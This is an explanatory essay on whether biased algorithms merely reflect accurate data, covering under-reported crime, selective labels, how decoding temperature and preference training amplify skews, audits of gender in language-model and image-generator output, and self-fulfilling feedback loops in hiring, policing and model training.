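Crime reporting rates are often low; *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) gives a rate of about 17% for Bolivia in 2025. The direction of the resulting error is hard to guess, however. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which assaults by Black offenders on Black victims had the highest reporting rate, 44%, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations of offender and victim. We might have expected few reports from Black neighbourhoods in the United States, because people are more likely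 to report crimes if they see the police as fair, according to research summarised in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025).

Risk scores for individuals have the same problem. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) calculated the scores that four risk tools would give to people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. On a scale of 0 to 100, Black people scored only 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than white people of the same sex, similar age and similar arrest history.

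Zilka and colleagues then estimated how many offences lay behind the arrests by dividing the number of arrests by the arrest rate. In the invented first district, for example, 40 recorded offenders divided by 0.4 gives the true figure of 100. They took arrest rates for different groups and offences from national surveys, assigned the missing offences to people by simulation, and matched people again on their estimated offences. The gap between Black and white people grew to between 4.5 and 11 points.

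The result depends on applying national arrest rates to one Texas county and on guesses about who committed the unrecorded offences. The gap between Black and white people remained when the researchers varied their assumptions. They found no similar increase for Hispanic people, but the survey of crime victims included too few of them to give reliable arrest rates.

These studies weaken one step in the defence of COMPAS, because the unequal base rates behind its unequal error rates are rates of arrest, and some of the difference may come from policing rather than offending. Nobody knows how much, and the share may be very different for drug offences and for robbery. Correcting the arrest data would not settle whether a court may use any difference in offending that remained.

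### Women's ages online

Official statistics record age, so researchers can use them to check whether stereotypes about age are accurate. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) report that working women in the United States are not systematically younger than working men. Yet in the nearly 1.4 million online images and videos they examined, women were consistently younger than men.

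For one part of the study, people judged the ages of faces in Google Images results for 3,434 kinds of people, such as doctors and neighbours. The judges could have been biased, but the researchers also found the age gap between women and men in photographs of celebrities whose real ages they knew. In these photographs, from the film site IMDb, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men.

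The comparison with official figures is rough, because they give ages by sex only for five broad industries, not for each occupation. Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of their categories to census occupations and grouped these by industry. In the official figures for sales, service and production work, women were older than men in every year the study examined, but in Google Images the men were older in all three industries.

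In June 2024, the researchers also had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write résumés for 54 occupations. It made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and gave them 0.9 years less experience. When it scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and age helped men more than women. The model is now old. The study also did not trace the age gap to particular training data, so the gap could have come from a later stage of training.

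Whether the pictures are wrong depends on their use. The IMDb photographs may accurately record whom the film industry puts in front of a camera, but they are a poor guide to the ages of women who work in shops or factories. A model trained on them cannot detect that they describe one unusual industry.

Inaccurate pictures can also mislead people. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants searched Google Images for people in various occupations, chose a picture for each, and then estimated the average age of workers in that occupation. Those who chose a picture of a woman guessed 5.5 years lower than those who chose a picture of a man for the same occupation.

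The study counts against the general claim that stereotypes survive because they are true. It tests only one stereotype, so it doesn't show that stereotypes are usually false, and the close match between GloVe and the labour statistics is evidence against that. Even for this stereotype, the associations in the text partly matched census figures on age. Someone who values accuracy has no reason to keep the false part, because a system that wrote résumés matching the census would be both more accurate and less stereotyped.

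### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes an outcome is missing from the records because of an earlier decision. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, a court sees whether defendants commit new crimes only if it releases them, and a child-protection hotline learns the outcome only of cases that staff decide to pursue. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem called verification bias, which arises because doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they choose to test.

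Suppose 1,000 people without savings apply to the invented bank, where such people repay 85% of the time. A loan officer interviews them and lends to the 200 who seem most reliable, of whom 190 repay. Of the 800 she refuses, 660 would have repaid.

| | Applicants | Would repay | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Refused | 800 | 660 | 82.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |

The bank's records contain only the first row. A model trained on them would predict that 95% of people without savings repay, since the records don't include the officer's impressions from the interviews. If the model replaced her, the bank would lend to all 1,000 and lose money, because it breaks even only if about 89% of borrowers repay. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that information seen only by the decision-maker makes the problem harder.

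Prejudice can make a group look better in lending records than it is. If a loan officer approves members of the group only when they are exceptionally strong applicants, the records will show that the group repays unusually well, and a model trained on those records could rate its members too highly. In other cases the records may make a group look worse than it is. Because the error can run in either direction, an auditor can't assume that it hurts the people who suffered discrimination.

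A common fix, reject inference, uses a model trained on approved applicants to fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants. This works only if approved and refused applicants with the same file would repay equally often, which is false in this example. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that without further assumptions, nobody can calculate a model's average error, or the gaps in its error rates, for all applicants.

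De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard statistical corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. If a bank has never lent to a certain kind of applicant, for example, giving more weight to the people it did lend to can't show whether such applicants would repay. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from cases on which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but they may agree because they share a prejudice.

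### How to test a label

To test a label, an auditor needs evidence that didn't pass through the decisions that produced it. A survey can provide this, as in Oakland and Bogotá, but surveys miss some people, including prisoners, and others don't answer truthfully. They are also rarely detailed enough. When Akpinar and colleagues divided their model's predictions by each district's reporting rate, the number of hot spots predicted in each district became more accurate. But the model still often picked the wrong square kilometres, because a district's reporting rate doesn't show where within it the unreported crimes happened.

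A second measure of the outcome is often easier to obtain. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with illnesses because the hospital already had both. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing possible labels on a small sample, and tests it on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. But two measures can share a fault. Costs and counts of diagnosed illnesses both miss people who never see a doctor, which is one reason to also check blood pressure and other physical measurements.

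The most direct test for selective labels is to approve some people at random. If the invented bank lent to a random 100 of the 800 applicants it had refused, about 82 or 83 would repay. The repayment rate in a sample of that size would usually be within 7 or 8 percentage points of the true rate, which is close enough to show that the 95% in the records was too high for these applicants. The test would cost the bank about $57,500 at its usual profits and losses.

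A court can hardly release dangerous defendants at random to see what they do. But if it assigns cases to judges at random and some judges are more lenient, researchers can observe what happens to some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. They still cannot observe how defendants whom every judge detains would behave if released.

Sometimes no independent measure exists. If an employer's only evidence of good work is managers' ratings, a second rating from the same managers will probably repeat any prejudice in the first. For crime records, *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing an area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern may be worth investigating, but the paper warns that it does not show how much crime is missing. If similar areas all under-report in the same way,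 none of them will look unusual.

Defenders of accuracy and their critics agree only when someone can show that a label is wrong. When nobody can, a defender may repeat Mayson's point that going back to human judgment wouldn't remove the problem. Lum and Isaac accept that human analysts often used the same data. But they reply that people could at least expect a police chief to justify a decision, while software that few people understand gives the same biased records undeserved authority.

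## Whether models match their data or exaggerate it

People often defend a biased system by saying that it only mirrors society. This defence works only if the training data is accurate and the system reproduces it faithfully. Log loss pushes a language model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its text, but a skew can grow when a system turns probabilities into the words or pictures that users see.

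### Choosing a word

Suppose that after "the engineer said that", a model gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30%. The software then has to choose a word, a step called decoding. If it draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, about 70% of the sentences will have "he", but if it always picks the likeliest word, all of them will.

A setting called temperature, *T*, covers the range in between. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

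$$q_i'=\frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the software squares them, so "he" gets 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. At 0.2 "he" gets 99%. Temperatures above 1 reduce the skew, and at 2 "he" falls to 60%. Two words that start out equally likely stay that way at every temperature, so a low setting can only magnify a skew that already exists.

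Lowering a model's temperature can greatly reduce the variety of its answers. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, complete 1,000 sentences about a man's job and 1,000 about a woman's. At the default temperature of 1, it produced 228 different jobs for men and 250 for women. At 0.1, it produced one job for men and two for women.

### Preference training

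Chatbots usually go through a further stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers and the developers push the model towards the ones people prefer. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this does when people disagree. Let *p* be the share of raters who prefer answer *y* to the only alternative, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability that the model gave *y* beforehand. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability is

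$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

Here β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers typically set it between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises *p* to a power between 10 and 100. If the original model was equally likely to give either of two answers and 80% of raters prefer one, then at β = 0.1 the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. If only 55% prefer it, the trained model still gives it 88% of the time.

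This magnifies whatever the raters prefer, whether or not it is a stereotype. If raters don't care whether the engineer in a story is a man, *p* is one half and the original 70% stays the same. If they slightly prefer stories with women engineers, training could reverse the skew, which may partly explain why post-training increased the number of women in OLMo's stories.

Slocum and colleagues trained a small model on people's preferences and asked it for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The stories tended to repeat the same doctor's name, the same gender and the same family relationship. Raising the temperature to 1.4 brought back some variety but also filled the stories with strings of characters that weren't words.

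Raters may also favour an answer because it is typical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to prefer responses to which the original model gave a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. But in the paper's own experiments, the output could also be more varied than the data it was supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

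### Guessing from weak evidence

Programs that label photographs can exaggerate for a different reason. Suppose women are 66 of the 100 people in a set of cooking photographs, and the pictures are so blurred that visible clues point to the right gender only 60% of the time. The clues will suggest a man in about 20 of the 34 photographs of men, but in about 26 of the 66 photographs of women. So even when the clues suggest a man, the person is more likely to be a woman, and a program that always picks the more likely gender will label all 100 as women.

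The program's probabilities still average 66%, so the exaggeration comes from reporting only the more likely label. Sharper pictures would remove the exaggeration. If the clues were right 95% of the time, the program would label 64 of the 100 as women. Phelps's employer had the same problem, because a poor test gave it little information beyond the group average. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when the evidence is poor enough, even the best possible classifier can give nearly everyone the same label, although the two labels are almost equally common in the data.

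*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) used pictures that each belonged to a category, which a program had to recognise, and to a group correlated with that category. The study varied how visible the category and the group were. The program exaggerated the link between them when the group was much easier to see than the category, and understated it when the group was hard to see.

The best-known demonstration on real photographs is *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which tested a program that labelled what was happening in a picture and who was doing it. Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training photographs, but 84% in the program's labels for new photographs of the same kind. For "tuning", the share of men rose from 88% to 100%. Across 212 activities the average increase was 5 percentage points, and it was 7.2 points where one gender had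 more than 70% of the training pictures.

However, only 46% of the activities showed any exaggeration, so the cooking example is not typical. The program also got both the activity and a given participant right only 24% of the time, so its output was often a guess, and we would expect a more accurate program to exaggerate less. The study's great strength is that it compared the output directly with the training data, which most later studies could not do.

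### GPT-2 and the labour statistics

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a language model exaggerates the gender differences between jobs in the real workforce. They had GPT-2 complete "The man works as a" and "The woman works as a" 7,000 times each, and matched 44 of its 50 most common jobs to US labour figures for 2019. For most jobs, GPT-2's share of women was close to the official figure. Where the two differed, GPT-2's share was usually closer to an even split. On average, it overstated the share of women by 8.7 percentage points in jobs where they are less than a quarter of the workforce, and understated it by 6.5 points in jobs where they are more than three-quarters.

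This fits the explanation based on decoding, since GPT-2 had no preference training and Kirk and colleagues left its temperature at 1. They suggest that people write more about exceptions, such as male nurses, than about the usual case.

GPT-2 nevertheless exaggerated how concentrated people are in a few jobs. Its five most common jobs for women accounted for 41% of the women it described, compared with 17% for the five most common jobs among real American women. For men the figures were 24% and 14%. It described 11% of women as nurses, when the true figure is about 4%. An auditor who checks only the share of nurses who are women would miss this, because a model can get that share about right and still greatly overstate the share of women who are nurses.

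### Recent audits

Newer studies mostly test systems that have been trained further after their initial training. In the largest of these studies, *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four language models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium) invent over 1.5 million American workers in 41 occupations. They made each request separately, at the default temperature, and compared the results with US labour figures for 2023.

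When pooled, the four models under-represented women by 6.1 points at the median occupation, where women are about 36% of real workers. The models also exaggerated existing skews, with too few women in mostly male jobs and too many in mostly female ones.

The 6.1-point figure depends on the model and on how the results are averaged. Van der Linden and colleagues also analysed each model separately and found that women were over-represented at the same point by 7 to 11 points in GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, and under-represented only in Gemini. Women were also slightly over-represented on a simple average across occupations.

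The lack of variety within each occupation is much clearer. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same gender, and Gemini 89%. Most occupations came out as nearly all men or nearly all women, so an average gap of a few points describes hardly any of them. The study's design can't show whether decoding or preference training caused this.

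The models did not always exaggerate the real gender majority. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, they reversed it, and in 20 of those they produced mostly women for an occupation where most workers are men. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models produced mostly female chefs. Gemini made 78% of its engineers women, compared with 15% in the labour figures.

The models almost entirely missed the pay gap between men and women. In the occupations with enough data, American men typically earn $7,592 a year more than women in the same job, but in three of the four models the typical gap was zero. The models seem to have learned what each job pays without learning that it pays men more. Gemini also misrepresented the workforce by making nearly every housekeeper a Hispanic woman; 99.9% were Hispanic.

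Image generators tilt more consistently towards men. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) asked 13 systems for one picture of a person in each of 75 professions, without mentioning gender.

| Professions | Men in US labour data | Men in global labour data | Men in the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 84.5% | 93.0% |
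| Neither | 49.8% | 52.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 19.7% | 22.5% |

The images exaggerated the majority in male professions by 11.9 points compared with the US figures. In female professions they roughly matched the workforce, and chance could explain the difference. The images contained more men than the workforce in all three rows of the table, and the gap was biggest in the professions with no stereotype. A general tilt towards men therefore explains the table better than Contreras's interpretation, that the images amplify stereotypes. The percentages for individual professions had a correlation of 0.87 with the US figures. Like the 0.90 correlation for word embeddings, this does not rule out exaggeration.

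The systems varied widely. Amazon's Nova Canvas drew men in 64% of the male professions and 38% of the female ones, so it understated the real difference. Runway's Gen-4 drew men in 96% of the male professions and 4% of the female ones. Yet Gen-4 had the lowest share of men overall, 47%, and would have looked nearly balanced if only the total were checked. Each system drew each profession only once, so the results for single systems are rough. Contreras also works for the company that sells the testing software.

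The tilt is even stronger in Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four versions of it to make 8,000 images of 20 occupations. Depending on the version, 1% to 18% of the scientists were women, compared with 48% in US labour data. Men also made up 58% of the images of jobs that women have historically dominated. In one version's images, only 22% of social workers were women, when the real figure is 82%. This result runs against the stereotype that social workers are women, so it can't be an exaggeration of that stereotype.

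The newest of the four versions had the smallest tilt, but the one before it had the largest. All four are old, so the results may not apply to the best current systems. In a small comparison of five jobs, 68.5% of the images from OpenAI's GPT-image-1 showed men, compared with 84.5% of those from the Stable Diffusion versions.

### Captions and prompts

All three audits compare a model's output with the workforce rather than with the training data, which most companies keep secret. The audits therefore can't show whether a model exaggerated its data or closely followed data that were already more skewed than the workforce, as OLMo's base model did.

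The training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion are public, so Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could make the comparison directly. For 62 occupations, they collected training images whose captions mentioned the job, and generated new ones with prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured amplification as how much further the generated images were from an even split than the training images:

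$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

Amplification is how much further the percentage of women is from 50% in the generated images than in the training images. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those that the model generated. These figures are 25 and 40 points from 50%, so amplification was 15 points. The average over all the occupations was 12.57 points.

Seshadri and colleagues then noticed that the captions and the prompts were worded differently. Captions stated the person's gender about 60% of the time, and more often when that gender was unusual for the job. Among the pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had captions that mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. The prompts never mentioned gender, so the fair comparison is with captions that don't mention it either. Among engineers with such captions, 10% were women, the same percentage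 as in the generated images.

Other differences mattered too. "President" in a caption often meant the head of a company or a basketball team, while the model mostly drew heads of state. So the researchers also selected the captions closest in wording to the prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 |
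| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions closest in wording to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates amplification because it includes captions that state a gender, such as "female mechanic". The model only has to follow those captions, and it drew the stated gender 98% of the time. Among captions that left gender out, amplification was 2.05 points. Some amplification also remains in the row above, at 4.35 points, and part of it may come from a separate component that interprets the prompt, whose training data are secret. But most of the apparent exaggeration came from comparing unlike things.

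This partly supports the claim that models only reflect their data. The model accurately copied how caption writers use the word "engineer" when they don't mention gender, but it did not copy the make-up of the profession. Someone who asks for a picture of an engineer still gets a woman only 10% of the time. The explanation mainly matters to developers, who might do better to rewrite the captions than to change the model.

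### Which baseline to use

For engineers, the size of the gap depends on what the generated images are compared with. The generated share of 10% is 15 points below the share in the training images as a whole, about 6 points below the share in the American workforce, and equal to the share in training images whose captions leave gender out. All three comparisons are correct, but they measure different things.

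Comparisons with the world also require a choice of country. The image generators in Contreras's study exaggerated the skew in male professions by 11.9 points relative to American figures, but by 8.5 relative to global ones. Kirk and colleagues chose American figures partly because about half of Reddit's traffic comes from the United States, and Reddit influenced what GPT-2 learned from. That is reasonable for GPT-2, but a user in Lagos or Seoul may be thinking of engineers in their own country. The figures can also be unreliable. Contreras, for example, asked four language models to look them up and used the median answer.

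The year of the comparison figures matters because a model learns from text and pictures that people made over several decades, while auditors compare its output with figures from a single recent year. If women's share of a job has grown, a model that copied its sources perfectly would appear to exaggerate men's share.

Job titles also complicate the comparison because one title can cover occupations with very different shares of women. The 48% figure for scientists combines fields such as physics (about 20% women), biology (50%) and psychology (75%). If "scientist" is taken to mean a physicist, the right comparison is 20%, and Stable Diffusion's 1% to 18% is still low but much less extreme. For cleaners, Gupta and Brown used 46%, an average of janitors (29% women) and housekeepers (89%). The images showed 8% to 20% women, which is below all three figures.

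Official categories can also distort comparisons of race. Van der Linden and colleagues report that the models under-represented White workers by 31 percentage points on average and Black workers by 9. But US statistics can count one person under several headings, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their workers, so a Hispanic worker who also counts as White in the official figures would usually count only as Hispanic in the models' output. This probably explains part of the gap for White workers, but it is less likely to explain why Black workers nearly disappeared from many occupations.

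Some researchers measure bias without comparing models to the workforce. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) scores language models by how evenly they distribute pronouns across "he", "she" and newer alternatives such as "xe" when writing about people in various jobs. The score excludes "they" because most models use it so often that it would dominate the result. For a profession that is 88% women, a model that matched the workforce would score about 0.3 out of 1. A model that used "he" and "she" equally often would score about 0.6, and only a model that used every pronoun equally often would score 1.

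That baseline suits someone who wants every reader to feel included, but it can't show whether a model exaggerates, because it penalises an accurate model too. The formula used by Seshadri and colleagues has a milder form of this problem because it measures distance from an even split. A job that went from 60% women in the training data to 60% men in the model's output would show no amplification. Seshadri and colleagues excluded such reversals from their averages.

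### Whether one picture can be accurate

These percentages describe large sets of outputs, but most people ask for one picture. About 16% of American engineers are women, and a single portrait of an engineer cannot reflect that proportion. It would not be a mistake for the portrait to show either a man or a woman.

We could instead measure how often the picture matches the gender of an engineer picked at random. A system that always draws a man would match 84% of the time. A system that draws women 16% of the time would match only 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), because it would sometimes draw a woman when the engineer was a man, or a man when the engineer was a woman. The system that is better at guessing individuals therefore gives the more distorted view of the profession, because it shows no women. Anyone who defends a system as "accurate" has to say whether they mean that it guesses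 individuals well or that it reproduces the proportions of the group.

The first kind has some appeal for guesses about a real person. When Google Translate chose a pronoun for the nurse in a Turkish sentence, the sentence may have been about an actual nurse, so the pronoun could be right or wrong. A picture can also be wrong when the request refers to particular people or events, as when Google's Gemini drew people of colour as Nazi soldiers. But a request for a picture of "an engineer" refers to nobody in particular.

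The second kind matters more when many people use the same system, since together they see thousands of the engineers it portrays. It matters even for one user who wants a group. A designer who asks a language model for a hundred typical customers or employees to plan a product around could get a hundred men, which would be an implausible group even though each man is plausible individually.

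## What happens when decisions change the pattern

The comparisons so far treated the world as fixed. But employers, banks and police act on predictions, and their actions can change what happens next. A pattern may then be accurate partly because people relied on it. Two economists have worked out how, as Arrow suggested, an employer's belief about a group can become true because the employer acts on it, even when the groups start out identical.

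### A belief that makes itself true

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) imagine workers from two groups who decide whether to train for a better job. Training costs some people more than others, but the distribution of costs is the same in both groups. An employer then decides who gets the better job, knowing each worker's group and test result but not whether the worker trained.

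In an invented example, the better job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. Trained workers pass the test 40% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained workers get an unclear result 20% of the time and otherwise fail. An employer gains $1,000 by giving the better job to a trained worker and loses $3,000 by giving it to an untrained one, so it wants to be at least 75% sure that a worker is trained.

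Employers hire workers who pass and reject those who fail, so their beliefs about a group matter only when a result is unclear. If they think that 80% of a group has trained, a worker with an unclear result still has a 92% chance of being trained, and they hire that worker. Members of the group are then certain to get the job if they train and have a 20% chance if they don't. Training raises their chances by 80 percentage points, which is worth $8,000. It costs less than that for 80% of the group, so 80% train.

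If employers think that only 40% of the other group has trained, they put the chance that an applicant with the same unclear result is trained at 67%. They reject that applicant. A trained worker from this group therefore gets the job only by clearly passing the test, so training is worth just $4,000, and 40% of the group trains.

| Per 1,000 workers | Employers expect 80% to train | Employers expect 40% to train |
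|---|---|---|
| Workers who train | 800 | 400 |
| Trained workers with an unclear result | 480 | 240 |
| Untrained workers with an unclear result | 40 | 120 |
| Workers who get the better job | 840 | 160 |
| Employers' profit | $680,000 | $160,000 |

Both beliefs are correct. In Phelps's formula the groups differ before the employer does anything, but here, as Coate and Loury put it, group identity is informative "only because employers expect it to" be. A program trained on these workers' records could be perfectly calibrated, so checking its predictions against real outcomes would reveal no error. But the hiring rule produces the difference between the groups, so the program's owner couldn't say that it merely reflects a difference that arose elsewhere. It would also be wrong to treat the gap as a difference in ability.

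Employers also lose money when they hold the lower belief, but no single employer can avoid that loss alone. Workers train before they know which employer they will meet, so if one firm among hundreds accepted unclear results, it would barely change the value of training and would lose about $333 on each unclear result. A vendor that screens applicants for many employers could have a larger effect, good or bad. If all employers came to believe that more than half of the group had trained, they would start accepting unclear results, and 80% of the group would then train.

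A law could instead require employers to give both groups the better job at the same rate. Coate and Loury show that this may end the stereotype or make it worse. Suppose the second group is a tenth of the workforce. The cheapest way to comply is to treat the first group as before and give the better job to everyone in the second group whose test result is unclear, plus some of those who failed. But the easier it is to get the job without training, the fewer people train. With the invented numbers, employers end up promoting three-quarters of those who fail, and only 20% of the group trains. Employers' opinion of the group is now lower than before, and still correct. Under other conditions, such as when the test is a poor guide to who has trained, the same law is certain to remove the stereotype.

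If employers had to treat workers with equal test results alike, both groups would have the same reason to train. Coate and Loury did not pursue such a rule because a regulator enforcing it would have to see everything the employer saw. This may be easier when a program decides from recorded inputs, though someone would still have to check whether any of those inputs stand in for group membership.

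The model shows that an accurate pattern can arise this way, but not that any particular pattern did. In reality, training is seldom equally easy for every group. When bad schools make it harder for one group, some of the gap would remain even if employers thought equally well of everyone.

### Cashiers and their managers

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) tested whether expectations change how people perform at work by studying new cashiers at 34 French supermarkets. A computer set the cashiers' shifts, so they worked with different managers on different days and couldn't choose which. The researchers measured the managers' bias with an Implicit Association Test that paired North African names with words for competent or incompetent workers.

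On days when their manager was more biased, cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names were absent more often, scanned items more slowly, took longer between customers and went home sooner after their shifts. The bias cost them an estimated 2.5% of their pay. Other cashiers showed no such change. The most likely reason seems to be neglect by managers rather than hostility. Minority cashiers didn't report that biased managers disliked them, and those managers were less likely to give them cleaning duties, but the cashiers were also less likely to remember those managers afterwards.

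On average, the store's minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well, but under unbiased managers the minority cashiers served 9% more customers than the majority cashiers. Glover and colleagues infer that the company had held minority applicants to a higher standard when hiring. A model trained on the average figures would rate the two groups as equally good at the job, when the minority cashiers were better at it and some managers' bias was lowering their performance.

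Because shifts were assigned almost at random, this is strong evidence that a manager can affect performance from one day to the next. It is weaker evidence for the whole loop in Coate and Loury's model, because each cashier had the same skills under every manager. The researchers also had no data on who got a second contract, and what the Implicit Association Test measures is disputed.

### Patrols and urns

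Workers in these examples really do behave differently, but in policing a loop can distort the records while the amount of crime stays the same. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain this with an urn of red and black balls. A police force has one officer and two areas. Each morning the officer draws a ball and puts it back, then patrols area A if it was red and area B if it was black. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the force's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer patrols A.

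Suppose crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. In the long run, A's share of the patrols could settle anywhere from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. The share depends largely on luck in the first few weeks, because the officer learns nothing about whichever area goes unvisited.

If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, then B eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime. But in this model, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour would usually need billions of recorded crimes before B got even 90% of the patrols. The drift is much faster if the force discards old data, as it does when it uses software trained only on recent months. Ensign and colleagues ran a version in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round, using the estimates of drug use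 in Oakland. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the busier of two areas, which should have received 56.7% of them.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in from both areas wherever the officer goes. Under the paper's formula, if reports count as much as the officer's own discoveries, the busier Oakland area gets about 60% of the patrols, which is a small error. But this result assumes that residents report crime equally often everywhere, and the survey in Bogotá found that they don't.

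The proposed correction is to discard the officer's discoveries in each area in proportion to how often the officer goes there. Suppose the officer goes to A on 900 days out of 1,000 and to B on the rest, and finds a crime on a tenth of visits to either area. The records will contain 90 crimes from A and 10 from B. If the force drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, it keeps nine from each, and the areas correctly look the same. It could also keep every record and give less weight to those from the area it patrols more. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the data for PredPol's published algorithm by discarding records this way, its predictions still fluctuated, but around the right ratio.

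The correction depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. It may fail if they stop more people in one area for the same behaviour, and it can't help with an area they never visit.

### Stable predictions and good ones

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects someone to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write θ for a model's parameters, ℓ for its loss, and D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results when someone uses the model. A stable model has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own use produces:

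$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Retraining a stable model changes nothing. An optimal model has the lowest loss once we allow for the fact that a different model would have produced different data:

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Their example of a biased coin also applies to loans. Suppose that if a bank treated everyone alike, 60% of one kind of borrower and 40% of another would miss a payment. The bank's predictions affect interest rates, which push each figure away from 50% by a quarter of the distance between the prediction and 50%. If the bank predicts 60% for the first kind, 62.5% miss a payment. It retrains, predicts 62.5%, and 63.1% miss a payment. After a few more rounds, the prediction settles at 63.3% and exactly matches the share who miss a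 payment, but the bank's own predictions caused 3.3 points of that share.

If the loss is squared error, the optimal model predicts 70% and 30%. The actual figures are then 65% and 35%, so both predictions are off by five points. Its average loss is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.2300 against 0.2322), because outcomes are easier to predict when their rates are further from 50%. The model is optimal in that it minimizes the bank's forecasting loss, but the riskier borrowers miss more payments than they would under either the stable model or equal treatment.

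Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss is well behaved and a small change to the model has only a small effect on the world. Under these conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together. Without them, retraining may never settle, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which it settles on the model with the highest loss. There can also be more than one stable model. In the invented labour market, 40% and 80% are both stable predictions for the same group. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable model produces cannot refute it. An auditor who looks only at current data therefore can't tell which of the two predictions is better.

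### Models that learn from other models

Language models and image generators can directly change the data used to train later models. People post the models' output online, where developers collect it, and developers also generate training examples on purpose. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) finds that bias stays stable if each model reproduces its training data faithfully, and that a larger share of human-made data also helps keep it stable.

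In the engineer example, a model gives "he" a probability of 70%. If it writes at a temperature of 1, a model trained on its output will also learn about 70%. At a temperature of 0.5, the first model writes "he" 84% of the time. A second model that learns from that output and uses the same setting will write "he" 97% of the time, and a third 99.9%. If half of each new training set is the original human text, the probability the models learn levels off at about 83%.

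Experiments with images have come close to the extreme case. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators and classifiers, each on the output of earlier ones. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data. They reduced the harm by choosing training batches in which every combination of group and label was well represented. They present this as a deliberate feedback loop to make up for past discrimination. Someone still has to decide what counts as good representation, because matching the previous model's output would carry its bias forward.

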